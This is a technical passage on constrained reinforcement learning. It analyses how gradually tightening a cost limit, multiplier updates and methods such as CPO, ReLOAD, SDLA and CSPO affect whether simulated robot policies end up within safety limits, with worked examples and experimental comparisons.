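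A diverging multiplier can mean either that no policy meets the target or that the learner can't reach one from its current policy. On the left-hand branch, the multiplier grows in the same way as the limit approaches 0.195, below which no policy is feasible. Slater's condition provides a partial check because it bounds the multiplier in a convex problem. At a limit of 0.795, the policy at the bottom of the left valley gives a bound of about 3.4, but the learner's multiplier is 8.96. A multiplier above the bound proves that the problem isn't convex in the policy's parameters. However, calculating the bound requires a policy that is strictly within the limit, and anyone who already has one could start training from it.

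### A catalogue of breaks

*Pathfollowing with Jumps in the Set of Local Minimizers* (Guddat, Vazquez and Jongen, 1990) treats optimization problems that change with one parameter. It builds on a classification of critical points that goes back to Jongen, Jonker and Twilt. *A modified standard embedding with jumps in nonlinear optimization* (Guddat, Guerra Vázquez and colleagues) restates this classification. At a critical point, the gradients of the reward and of the active limits (those the policy uses up exactly) are linearly dependent. In almost every smooth problem, each critical point is one of five types.

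| Type | What holds at the point | What a tightening schedule meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The conditions of the implicit function theorem | A smooth path |
| 2 | An active limit has a multiplier of zero | A limit starts or stops mattering; the path bends or turns back |
| 3 | Reward minus priced cost has no curvature in some direction along the limit | A fold with a finite multiplier |
| 4 | The gradients of the active limits are dependent, and there are no more such limits than parameters | A fold with a diverging multiplier; the feasible piece may vanish |
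| 5 | The gradients are dependent, and there is one more active limit than parameters | A switch to other active limits, or a vanishing piece |

A network with thousands of weights and a single cost limit can't reach a type 5 point. The concern is types 3 and 4, which affect safety differently. The bottom of the right valley is a type 4 point, where the cost gradient is zero, so no small change to the policy reduces cost.

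A type 3 fold occurs, for example, with two parameters *x* and *y*, a cost of *y*, and a reward of *y* + *x*(*y* − 1) − *x*³/3. When the cost limit is *d*, the best nearby policy has *x* = √(*d* − 1) and a multiplier of 1 + √(*d* − 1). As *d* falls to 1, this solution merges with a second one at *x* = −√(*d* − 1) and both disappear, while the multiplier smoothly approaches 1. Below that limit, *x* drifts far away, but the learner can still obey the limit by lowering *y*. The multiplier therefore does not signal an approaching type 3 fold, though such a fold by itself removes only the learner's solution and not its ability to meet the limit.

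Guddat and colleagues also state conditions under which a path of stationary points runs all the way to the target:

- The feasible set is never empty and stays within a bounded region.
- Every critical point on the way is one of the five types.
- The problem has a unique stationary point near the start.
- At every feasible point and every stage, some direction reduces all the active inequality constraints at once.

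When there is one cost limit, the last condition means that no policy whose cost lies between the target and the starting limit may have a cost gradient of zero. The schedule from 2 to 0.3 violates this condition twice, at the ridge and at the bottom of the right valley, while the schedule from 0.7 to 0.3 satisfies it. The condition is demanding for a neural network, whose cost surface may have many flat points. Guddat and colleagues point out that when the condition fails, small changes to the problem generally can't restore it.

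Their own construction is close to a tightening schedule. It loosens each inequality constraint by (1 − *t*)/*t* as *t* rises from 0 to 1, so the loosening falls from 9 at *t* = 0.1 to 1 at *t* = 0.5 and zero at the end. Each feasible set contains the later ones, as it does when a cost limit falls. But in one of their test problems, which has just two variables, no curve of stationary points connects the starting point to the solution they found. Their method still reached it because it also follows other critical points and can jump between curves.

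A gradual schedule fails most simply when no policy can satisfy the constraints. If the schedule only lowers one limit, each feasible set contains the next, so every earlier problem has a solution if the final one does. A schedule that changes several things at once doesn't guarantee this. In the older construction that Guddat and colleagues modify, the feasible set can be empty halfway through even though the first and last problems have solutions.

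Bifurcations usually come from symmetry. Suppose a hazard lies directly between the wheeled robot and its goal. Under a loose limit the best route goes straight through, but as the limit tightens, the robot has to swerve left or right. Both sides are equally good at first, so training settles on one by chance, and that side may be a dead end under a tighter limit. With a slight asymmetry, one branch continues smoothly and the other starts separately at a fold.

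Some bifurcations leave no stable solution nearby, so the solver jumps. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) studies the trade-off between flexibility and the amount of material in structural design. Most of its solution curves are continuous, and bifurcations cause most of the inflections and discontinuities in the rest. The paper suggests detecting bifurcations of this kind by looking for jumps and hysteresis, which means that the result depends on whether the limit was tightened or loosened to reach its current value. The two-valley problem also shows hysteresis. At a limit of 1, a learner that tightened from 2 sits at *x* = 1.18, and one that loosened from 0.3 sits at −0.45. Running a schedule in both directions is therefore an easy test for hidden branches, at least in a simulator.

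### Jumps in convex problems

Convexity removes separate valleys, but the best policy can still jump. Bellon, Henrion and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Varying Semidefinite Programming*, classify what the solution can do in semidefinite programs, a family of convex problems that includes linear programs. They assume that some strictly feasible solution exists at all times and that the data change continuously. After a stretch with a unique solution, a point on the path must be one of six types:

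1. At a regular point, the solution is unique and changes smoothly.
2. At a non-differentiable point, it is unique and continuous but has a kink.
3. At a discontinuous isolated multiple point, many solutions tie for a moment, and then uniqueness returns.
4. At a discontinuous non-isolated multiple point, many solutions suddenly tie and go on tying.
5. At a continuous bifurcation point, one solution splits gradually into several.
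6. At an irregular accumulation point, infinitely many jumps or bifurcations pile up.

Each type has an example. For the third, Bellon and colleagues minimize *tx* + *ty* + *z* over 3 × 3 correlation matrices with entries *x*, *y* and *z*. Just before and just after *t* = 0, the solution is close to (0, 0, −1), but at *t* = 0 every point on an edge is optimal. A solver that lands at one end of the edge has to move back toward (0, 0, −1) once *t* changes. In the example for the sixth type, the solution flips between two sides at *t* = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the flips get smaller as *t* approaches zero.

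The last three types can't occur if the data are polynomials in *t* and the optimality equations are nonsingular at one or more moments. There are then only finitely many kinks and momentary ties. A limit that falls linearly is a polynomial, so this result applies to small CMDPs with such a limit if they satisfy the other assumptions.

Kinks are harmless for safety but easy to overlook. As a rule of thumb, the best achievable value may change more smoothly than the solution that achieves it (Still, 2018, *Lectures on Parametric Optimization*), so a smooth reward curve is weak evidence that the policy is changing smoothly.

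Momentary ties matter when engineers raise a penalty weight step by step and keep the limit fixed. In the two-route problem, the short route earns 4 more reward and incurs 5 more cost, so the robot always takes it when the weight is below 0.8 and never takes it when the weight is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, every mixture of the two routes is equally good. However slowly the weight rises, the optimal policy's cost jumps from 5 to 0. Gradually lowering the limit instead takes the optimal policy through all the intermediate mixtures.

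### Decentralized control

Gradual change provably works in the control problem that Perdomo and colleagues studied, where the controller has access to the entire state. That guarantee does not carry over to decentralized control, where each actuator may use only some of the sensor readings, as in a power grid with local controllers.

Ding, Feng and Lavaei (2019) show in *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* that, in some of these problems, the number of separate pieces in the feasible set grows exponentially with the size of the system. The cost function rises without bound toward the edge of each piece, so every piece has its own local minimum. An ordinary local search with small steps stays in the piece where it starts, and only a tiny fraction of pieces may contain a good controller.

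Feng and Lavaei (2019), in *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping*, ask whether making the system artificially easier to stabilize helps. Damping, the device behind discount annealing, works much like a looser limit because every controller that stabilizes the system still does so with more damping, and at a lower cost. Their main example has four state variables, and its set of stabilizing controllers has at least five separate pieces. From 1,000 random starts they found five locally optimal controllers, then raised the damping from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.002 and tracked each solution. All the inferior solutions had disappeared by a damping of about 0.2, and the search always followed the same path after that. Lowering the damping from that point back to zero led to a stabilizing controller with a lower cost.

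Feng and Lavaei prove that only one local optimum remains once the damping is large enough, for a class of controllers in which each block of actuators uses its own block of readings. They also ran 100 random systems with three state variables and found no more than one path in 92 of them.

The difficulty lies in removing the damping, because damping can create locally optimal controllers that don't stabilize the undamped system. A learner that settles on one of these is in the same position as the learner in the right-hand valley. In one of the random systems, the search followed a loop, passing through different controllers when the damping was lowered than when it was raised again. The general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist, and Feng and Lavaei don't expect a guarantee that their procedure will end with the best controller, or even a stabilizing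 one.

### Fine-tuning around an obstacle

The same problem arises in robotics when a new task requires a robot to pass an obstacle on the other side. Two trajectories belong to the same homotopy class if one can be continuously deformed into the other without crossing an obstacle. Routes to the left and right of a pillar, for example, are in different classes. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes* (Cao, Kwon and Sadigh, 2021) extends the idea to any set of states that carries a large penalty, such as unsafe joint angles.

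They prove that if the policy and the environment respond continuously to small changes, a continuous change in the policy's parameters deforms its trajectories continuously. Fine-tuning with small enough steps must therefore produce trajectories that pass through the obstacle on the way from one class to the other. The penalty there is large, and its gradient points back toward the class the policy started in.

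The theorem measures the distance between random trajectories by the farthest that any bit of probability has to move, so shifting even one percent of runs from the left side to the right counts as a full jump. Under this measure, a robot that steers by a continuous rule with a little noise is trapped, but the theorem doesn't apply to a robot that can gradually change its odds of going left, because that robot violates the continuity assumption.

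Cao and colleagues' remedy is a tightening schedule. They remove the obstacle penalty, train on the new task until the policy has moved over, and then restore the penalty by raising its weight or enlarging the penalized region. The table shows how many training steps, in thousands, each approach needed to come close to the desired reward. Where they ran both versions of the remedy, the table shows the faster one.

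| Task | Remove and restore the penalty | Fine-tune directly | Train from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, smallest barrier | 117 | 141 | 55 |
| Navigation, largest barrier | 112 | 241 | 77 |
| Navigation, two barriers, switching sides at the first | 47 | over 300 | over 300 |
| Lunar lander, left to right | 75 | over 300 | 232 |
| Robot arm reaching round a wall, left to right | 309 | over 500 | over 500 |
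| Four-legged robot, leg from low to high | 1,420 | 2,059 | 2,290 |
| Feeding robot, spoon from up to down | 416 | over 2,000 | 494 |

"Over" means that more than half of the runs had not succeeded by the cutoff. Cao and colleagues used five seeds for the arm and single-barrier navigation tasks, and ten for the rest. The remedy beat direct fine-tuning in every row, but in single-barrier navigation, training from scratch was faster for three of the four barrier sizes. The experiments measured training time, not how often the finished policies enter the penalized states.

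Loosening works here because the new task rewards the robot for being on the correct side, so the robot moves there once the penalty is gone. In the two-valley problem, the reward favors the side that later becomes infeasible, so the relaxed stage moves the policy toward that side. Before choosing a schedule, engineers should check whether the best policy under the loose limit is on the same side as a policy that meets the target.

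When the penalty is restored by raising its weight, Cao and colleagues prove only that each stage improves the reward on the final task. When it is restored by enlarging the region where it applies, they prove that the schedule reaches the optimal policy, provided there is a single connected barrier, the first region already separates the old route from the new one, and each enlargement is small enough for learning to keep up.

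### Ways past a break

Arclength continuation follows a curve round a fold by treating the limit as one more unknown. Each step covers a fixed distance Δ*s* along the curve, in whatever direction the curve is heading:

$$\dot\theta_0\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)+\dot d_0\,(d-d_0)=\Delta s .$$

Here (θ₀, *d*₀) is the current point, and the dotted quantities are the components of the curve's direction there. In the two-valley problem, the method moves left from *x* = 0.96 as the limit rises from 0.794 to 1.511 at the ridge, then continues to *x* = −0.87 as the limit falls to 0.3. A schedule that only tightens can't follow this path, because the limit has to nearly double before it can fall.

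Loosening the limit in an ordinary training run doesn't do the same job, because the points between the valley and the ridge are the worst policies in the right-hand piece, and a learner that maximizes reward moves back toward *x* = 1.43. The method needs an equation solver with accurate derivatives. The solver must also put an adjustable weight on reward as well as on cost, since the usual multiplier is infinite at the fold. Inequality constraints add further obstacles. *Optimization with Equality and Inequality Constraints Using Parameter Continuation* (2019) shows that the algorithm may get past a singular point if the two branches that end there point in compatible directions, but can't get past others.

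Probability-one homotopies use a random starting point. Under suitable conditions, a path to a solution exists from almost every starting point. Sun (2026), in *A path-following framework on fiber bundle for variational inequalities*, notes that the existence of a path doesn't by itself provide a reliable way to follow it, especially if the path has singular points.

Another option is to rule out singular points in advance. *Mixed-Integer Path-Stable Optimisation, with Applications in Model-Predictive Control of Water Systems* (Baayen and Marecek, 2020) does this for rivers with adjustable weirs. A path-stable formulation has no singular feasible points at any stage. If it also starts from a convex objective with linear constraints, and its feasible points stay connected, continuation finds the global optimum. One of the paper's small examples, which maximizes a coordinate on a circle, is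 path-stable only because a bound keeps the solver away from where the constraint's gradient vanishes. Someone has to prove these properties for each problem. This is unlikely to work for neural networks, because different weights that give the same policy already make the equations singular.

A barrier method approaches the solution through the interior of the feasible set, but this doesn't guarantee an unbroken path either. Basu and Mohammad-Nezhad (2025), in *On the convergence of critical points on real algebraic sets*, show that in nonconvex problems the usual interior path may not exist even when Slater's condition holds. They also prove new conditions under which it exists and converges. Similarly, in the two-valley problem, a policy with a constraint value of only 0.195 meets the 0.3 target with room to spare, but its existence doesn't help a learner in the other valley.

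The method of Guddat and colleagues deliberately jumps between curves instead of following one continuously. It searches from folds and other critical points for a direction that leads to a different curve. No such direction exists when the feasible piece around the learner shrinks to a point and vanishes, because no feasible neighbor is left. This happens at *x* = 0.96, so the method fails at the break that matters most for safety.

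Ding and colleagues use very large steps to jump between separate pieces of the feasible set. Their search starts with a large step and shortens it until the new controller stabilizes the system and lowers the cost enough. In their experiments, such steps often landed in a different piece, sometimes a worse one. They prove that some sequence of downhill steps leads to the global optimum from almost every starting point, but finding the right step sizes can be as hard as solving the original problem. In the two-valley problem, a jump from 0.96 to −0.87 improves reward minus penalty once the penalty weight exceeds 3.7, but the learner has to try a step of 1.83 to discover this. A trust region is designed to prevent such large steps, and on real equipment each trial may mean running an untested policy.

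Sun offers a more systematic way round singular points. The method solves variational inequalities, a class of problems that includes finding the stationary points of a function on a convex set. It tracks a candidate solution together with a set of barrier parameters, and when a singular point lies ahead, it gets past the point by changing the parameters while holding the candidate fixed. Sun proves convergence without assuming that the objective is convex, and the algorithm reached a precision of 10⁻⁵ on all 6,400 random test problems, which had up to 1,024 dimensions. However, the feasible set must be a convex polytope with known corners, or a set that such a polytope can approximate. The occupancy measures of a small CMDP form such a set, but linear programming already solves that case. The set of network weights that meet a cost limit is generally not convex and may be in several pieces.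 Even on a suitable set, the method may return a stationary point that is far from the best policy.

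## What training algorithms guarantee about the last policy

Even where a smooth solution path exists, training may not end on it. The standard proofs for multiplier methods apply to an average over all the policies produced during training, but engineers deploy the last one.

### What zero duality gap settles

A multiplier method replaces the cost limit with a price on cost. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this replacement loses nothing in principle. For a price λ, let

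$$G(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\;\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big].$$

*G*(λ) is never less than the best return under the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the minimum of *G* over λ and that best return. It is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible. The proof extends the concavity argument for finite CMDPs to continuous states and actions.

The result nearly holds for neural networks that can closely approximate every policy. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, its visit frequencies differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. The one-parameter policy in the two-valley problem is much less flexible because it can't randomize. At a limit of 0.3, its best return is −0.87, while *G* never falls below −0.67, the return of the mixture, so the gap is at least 0.2.

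A zero gap doesn't provide a way to find the policy. Paternain and colleagues point out that calculating *G* for even one Lagrange multiplier means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. The correct multiplier doesn't identify the right policy either. In the two-route example, every mixture of the routes is equally good at the correct multiplier of 0.8, including mixtures that break the limit.

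### Circling the solution

In practice the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ and the policy together, and each adjustment changes what the other should be. In the two-route example with a limit of 1, the solution is *q* = 0.2 and λ = 0.8. Suppose *q* is 0.4. The cost is then 2, so λ rises and pushes *q* down. By the time the cost is back at 1, λ is well above 0.8, so *q* keeps falling. Once the cost is below 1, λ starts to fall, and eventually *q* rises again.

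If both updates are simultaneous and use the same step size η, every step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + 25η²). With η = 0.02, the distance doubles about every 140 steps until *q* or λ hits a bound. Near the solution, the cost averages about 1 over each loop, even though the policy breaks the limit for half of that loop.

The textbook guarantee covers this average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that, to use it, engineers would have to store every policy from training and deploy one drawn at random. The limit then holds on average over the draw, but the policy drawn may exceed it by a lot. They also show a standard multiplier method oscillating without settling on a problem with only two actions and no changing state.

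Averaging over seeds can also hide the problem. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked stable when averaged across seeds, but a single run swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which satisfied it but earned little reward. Runs that swing at different times cancel out in the average, so you can learn little from a flat curve about which behavior any one run will end on.

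Moskovitz and colleagues also found that an established benchmark used limits too extreme to cause oscillation. When a limit is very loose or very strict, either reward or cost dominates, so the policy has little to alternate between. A schedule that starts loose and ends strict may pass through intermediate limits that do cause oscillation, so good results at the loose and strict limits don't guarantee stable training between them.

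### Optimistic updates

ReLOAD's remedy is to use a short forecast in each update. If *g*<sub>*k*</sub> is the current gradient, the update uses

$$\tilde g_k = 2g_k-g_{k-1},$$

which is the current gradient plus its latest change. This makes the price stop rising sooner when the cost is already coming down. In the two-route example with η = 0.02, the distance from the solution now halves about every 140 steps instead of doubling. Both the policy and the multiplier have to use the forecast. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that there are problems in which making only one of them optimistic fails to bring the last iterate to the solution.

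The ReLOAD paper proves that the last iterate converges when updates are made to the occupancy measure, where the problem is linear in the policy variable. It has no proof for updates to a network's weights and tests that case by experiment, with eight seeds. In a problem with two states, where the agent may take the rewarded action at most half the time, the ordinary method kept circling, while ReLOAD settled near the solution. Averaging the policies worked when the agent used a table of probabilities, but averaging the weights of a network did not.

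The researchers then chose five simulated robot tasks with limits that make ordinary methods oscillate. ReLOAD had the highest final score on all five. On the walking task, it learned a kneeling walk that moves forward while staying low, a compromise the ordinary method missed. The score is the task reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so it can't show how many of the eight final policies kept to the limit, which a claim of reliable safety would need to establish.

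### Theorems about the last iterate

Several later proofs also give a convergence rate for the last policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier together. One adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a small penalty that keeps the multiplier from drifting. The other uses optimistic gradients. Both proofs assume that a strictly feasible policy exists.

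Lu and colleagues start from a nested method, which solves the learning problem almost completely for each penalty on constraint violations before changing the penalty. They then cut this inner loop to a single policy update and prove that the last policy still converges. The table, based on their comparison of results for policies stored as tables of probabilities, shows how much more computation each guarantee needs when the permitted error shrinks to a tenth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

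| Method | Extra computation for a tenth of the error | Must every state be a possible starting state? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues, optimistic | No rate stated | No | |
| Ding, Zhang and colleagues, regularized | 1,000,000 times | Yes | Every action keeps a minimum probability |
| Ding, Zhang and colleagues, optimistic | A fixed additional amount | Yes | Constants in the rate may be unbounded |
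| Lu and colleagues, nested | 100 times | No | Accurate solution at every price |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop | 100,000 times | No | |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop with a good start | About 3,200 times | No | Accurate solution at the first price |

The requirement about starting states is a problem for safety work. A robot that always starts upright at the same door violates it, and nobody wants to start an episode in the states of most concern, such as lying at the bottom of a stairwell. The main advance in the 2026 paper is therefore that it removes this requirement. The paper also extends the result to policies built from a fixed set of features, provided the features are expressive enough. Lu and colleagues say that existing proofs for richer policy classes often need overly restrictive assumptions.

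These theorems all assume a fixed limit, so they apply to a schedule only once the limit has stopped changing. The inner problem is to maximize reward minus the multiplier times the cost, which doesn't involve the limit. A policy that has fully converged at one limit therefore already solves the first inner problem at the next limit, if training keeps the same multiplier. This is the good start in the last row, and it favors schedules that let training converge at each limit before tightening it.

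The theorems also allow the last policy to exceed the limit by the permitted error. Ding, Zhang and colleagues note that training against a slightly stricter limit can remove this violation. This again requires that some policy can stay below the limit by some margin.

### How far a moving limit leaves the policy behind

A falling limit creates a problem that appears even without oscillation. The size of the effect follows from the multiplier update alone; the calculation here is the author's own. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, adding up the updates gives

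$$\lambda_N-\lambda_0=\eta\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d_k\big).$$

The price can rise only while the policy is over the limit. Suppose a schedule lowers the limit from 100 to 25 over 500 updates, the price has to rise by 2 over that time, and η is 0.001 per unit of excess cost. The excess must then average

$$\frac{2}{0.001\times 500}=4 .$$

If the penalty needed to enforce the limit rises at a constant rate, the policy stays about 4 units over the limit almost throughout. When the limit reaches 25, the policy is still at about 29, even though every update worked as designed.

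A slower schedule reduces the excess per update but not the total, which is 2/0.001, or 2,000, however many updates the schedule takes. Over 5,000 updates, the excess averages 0.4 per update. A larger η reduces the total but risks larger swings.

Training therefore needs to hold the limit at its target for a period. In the example, raising the Lagrange multiplier by 2 lowers the cost by 75, or 37.5 per unit. At an excess of 4, the multiplier rises by 0.004 per update, which lowers the cost by 0.15. Once the limit stops moving, the excess therefore shrinks by 3.75 percent per update and takes about 100 updates to fall from 4 to 0.1. This assumes that the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier. A real network adapts more slowly and would need more updates.

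The excess also depends on the shape of the schedule, because what matters is how fast the limit is falling near the end. Shperberg and colleagues use a cosine schedule that falls fastest just as it reaches the target. With the same numbers, it would leave the policy about 6 units over the limit. Their exponential schedule slows down and would leave it about 2.5 units over. Their adaptive schedule lowers the limit only after reward and cost have levelled off and the cost is within the current limit, which gives the penalty weight time to adjust at each stage.

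How the multiplier value needed to enforce the limit changes during tightening depends on the problem. In the two-route example, it stays the same as the limit falls from 5 toward 0, so the multiplier doesn't need to keep adjusting. Near the fold in the two-valley problem, the needed value grows without bound, and the multiplier couldn't keep up under any schedule that tightens the limit at a fixed speed.

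The multiplier can also fall behind when the limit is fixed, if the agent suddenly discovers a more rewarding and more dangerous behavior. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle wider than its safe zone. Under a multiplier method, the robot roughly kept to the limit until around iteration 350, when it learned how to run. Its safety violations then spiked because the multiplier needed to enforce the limit rose faster than the actual multiplier could. Starting with a very high multiplier kept a simpler robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward. A holding period should therefore continue until the reward has stopped improving, not just until violations first drop below the limit.

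### The bound for constrained policy optimization

The same paper introduced CPO, which avoids a slowly climbing multiplier by calculating a new one from scratch at every update. If each update solves CPO's constrained problem exactly, the next policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here δ is the limit on how much one update may change the policy, measured by average KL divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one.

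The second term accounts for error in CPO's estimate of the change in cost. The true change depends on the states the new policy will visit, but CPO has data only from the old policy, so it uses the old policy's states instead. Achiam and colleagues bound the error by 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. The cap δ keeps that difference below √(δ/2), which gives the formula.

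With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is

$$\frac{0.1414\times 0.99\times 0.1}{0.0001}\approx 140 .$$

For a limit of 25, CPO therefore guarantees a cost of at most 165. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy already satisfies this bound. If ε stayed at 0.1, reducing the second term to 1 would require δ of about 0.0000005. Smaller updates also reduce ε, so δ wouldn't have to be that small, but training would still be much slower.

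*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends this analysis to a constraint that accounts for the spread of costs, and its bound likewise loosens as γ approaches 1. Neither analysis includes the error from estimating costs with a finite number of episodes.

Shperberg and colleagues work out what a schedule does to the bound. They replace *d* with *D*(*b*), the limit at episode *b*:

$$J_c(\pi_{b+1})\le D(b)+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

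Gradual tightening changes only the first term. Once *D*(*b*) equals the target, the formula is the same as for a run that used the target from the start, so in this analysis gradual tightening neither helps nor harms the last policy. It does permit more cost during training. With a linear schedule over *B* episodes, the first term averages halfway between the starting limit and the target. Going from 100 to 25 gives an average of 62.5 per episode, compared with 25 under the strict limit.

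The bound also requires each update to have a feasible solution, and a large cut in the limit can leave none. CPO then takes a step to reduce cost alone, and the bound doesn't apply until an update can meet the limit again. In practice, CPO also replaces the exact problem with linear and quadratic approximations and estimates their terms from samples.

In the original experiments, which used five or ten seeds per task, CPO still kept the average cost close to the limit. Ray and colleagues later measured much larger violations on a harder set of tasks, and Shperberg and colleagues report that CPO often broke the final limit with or without a schedule. The first paper's good results therefore reflect its tasks and tuning more than the theorem.

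### Recent changes to the multiplier

Two methods from 2026 make the multiplier respond faster. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case where an algorithm picks the best multiplier λ for a fixed policy. This means minimizing λ(*d* − *c*), where *c* is the policy's cost and *d* is the limit. The best multiplier is zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value whenever it is above. With a limit of 25, a policy whose cost moves from 24.9 to 25.1 would go from no penalty to the maximum. Ordinary updates avoid this jump by changing the multiplier a little at a time, which causes the lag.

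Their method, SDLA, calculates the multiplier afresh from each batch of episodes, using a formula without the jump. Between its lower and upper bounds, the multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda=\beta\,\big(c+m(\lambda)-d\big),$$

where β sets the strength of the response and *m* is an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. If every episode costs the same, *m* equals *c*, and the penalty starts at half the limit. With a limit of 25 and β = 0.1, it is zero at a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at a cost of 25.

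Because this multiplier has no memory, it would rise immediately when a schedule cut the limit, and the total of 2,000 in the lag calculation wouldn't apply. However, training may settle above or below the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that it settles on the optimum if β equals the optimal multiplier divided by the value of *m* at that multiplier. The required β generally changes as the limit tightens, so a β that suits a limit of 100 may be wrong at 25. Their convergence proof also requires tables of probabilities and a β small enough that the policy and the multiplier don't respond too strongly to each other.

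The tests of SDLA used simulated robots with speed limits, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The results below compare SDLA with PPO-Lagrangian, a common multiplier method. The violation rate is the share of logged training updates at which cost exceeded the limit.

| Task and method | Violation rate during training | Average final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 38.7% | 22.5 |
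| Four-legged robot, SDLA | 6.7% | 19.7 |
| Two-legged walker, PPO-Lagrangian | 41.7% | 13.5 |
| Two-legged walker, SDLA | 13.0% | 14.2 |

SDLA's large improvement is in safety during training. PPO-Lagrangian's average final cost was already within the limit on four of the five robots tested, and on the walker it was slightly lower than SDLA's. On the fifth, a swimming robot, SDLA reduced the average final cost from 28.0 to 20.4. On a separate benchmark that uses camera images, SDLA was the only one of seven methods to keep its average cost within the limit in all 18 settings, though the other methods' results came from archived runs.

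An ablation suggests that the early penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. A simpler version that also starts penalizing at half the limit but ignores the current average cost had a 24.8 percent violation rate on the four-legged robot and an average final cost of 25.5.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the ordinary multiplier and add a correction while the policy is over the limit. The correction depends on how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters. If the excess is *g* and the slope is ‖∇*g*‖, the nearest point on the boundary is roughly *g*/‖∇*g*‖ away. A flat cost surface needs a long step to get back, while on a steep one a long step overshoots. The policy update therefore uses an effective multiplier

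$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,\max(g,0)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^{2}},$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the correction tries to remove. The published version adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it from reaching zero. The extra term disappears at the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

Training still needs a holding period with this correction. The multiplier λ follows the ordinary rule, so it rises by 2 only after the same total excess of 2,000. The extra term can make the excess smaller at any one time, but some of it then lasts longer.

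Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, again with five seeds and a limit of 25. CSPO's final cost was within the limit on all nine, ranging from 4.8 on the swimming robot to 24.5 on the four-legged one. PPO-Lagrangian finished over the limit on four tasks, reaching 30.5 at worst, and CPO reached 33.3 on a task where a robot car presses buttons. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarter of the results. This makes comparisons between methods steadier, but it can hide a single bad run out of five, which is the result that matters most for reliability.

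Both papers kept the limit fixed within each run, so neither shows how well its method works when the limit falls during training. Neither correction would help a learner stuck in a poor local optimum, because strengthening the penalty doesn't move it out.

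## Experiments comparing tightened limits with fixed limits

To find out how tightening a limit during training affects the final policy, researchers have to train the same algorithm twice, once with a falling limit and once with the target limit from the start, and change nothing else. Few published experiments do this. Most new methods combine a falling limit with other changes, so researchers can't attribute a better result to the falling limit unless they also run the method with the limit fixed.

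### The cost-limit curriculum

Shperberg and colleagues ran the clearest comparison on a standard benchmark. Their cost-limit curriculum leaves the training algorithm alone and changes only the limit it has to enforce. Each preset schedule has the form

$$d(p)=d_{\text{target}}+w(p)\,(d_{\text{start}}-d_{\text{target}}),$$

where *p* is the fraction of training completed and *w* falls from 1 to 0. The table applies the three versions to the wheeled robot, whose limit falls from 100 to 25.

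| Schedule | *w*(*p*) | Limit halfway | Limit at 90% | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − *p* | 62.5 | 32.5 | 62.5 |
| Cosine | cos(π*p*/2) | 78.0 | 36.7 | 72.7 |
| Exponential | (e<sup>−*p*</sup> − e<sup>−1</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−1</sup>) | 53.3 | 29.6 | 56.4 |

In a simulator, the starting limit could be infinite, but the formulas require a finite number. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running the agent without a limit for a few episodes and using the cost it incurs as the starting limit.

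Their adaptive schedule compares the last *W* episodes with the *W* before them and then does one of three things:

1. If average reward or average cost has changed by more than 10 percent, the limit stays where it is.
2. If both have settled and the average cost *C* is within the current limit, the limit drops to the larger of *d*<sub>target</sub> and *C* − (*C* − *d*<sub>target</sub>)/(*B* − *b*), where *B* − *b* is the number of training episodes left.
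3. If both have settled but the cost is over the limit, the algorithm adds random noise to the policy so that the agent tries something else.

The new limit depends on the policy's measured cost, not on the old limit. For example, if a policy has a cost of 60 under a limit of 80, the target is 25, and 1,000 episodes remain, the next limit is 59.965. This is well below the old limit but only 0.035 below the policy's current cost, so if that cost doesn't fall further by itself, the limit can stay far above 25 for most of training.

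The main experiments had Safety Gym's car robot drive to a goal, press a button or push a box, all at the benchmark's hardest level, where hazards are dense. Each run lasted 10 million steps. The schedule set the limit for the first 95 percent of the run, and the deployment limit applied for the last 5 percent, whatever the schedule had reached. If each update uses 30,000 steps, a common setting on this benchmark, that last part contains only about 17 updates. Shperberg and colleagues combined each schedule with PPO-Lagrangian and with CPO, and ran every combination with five seeds.

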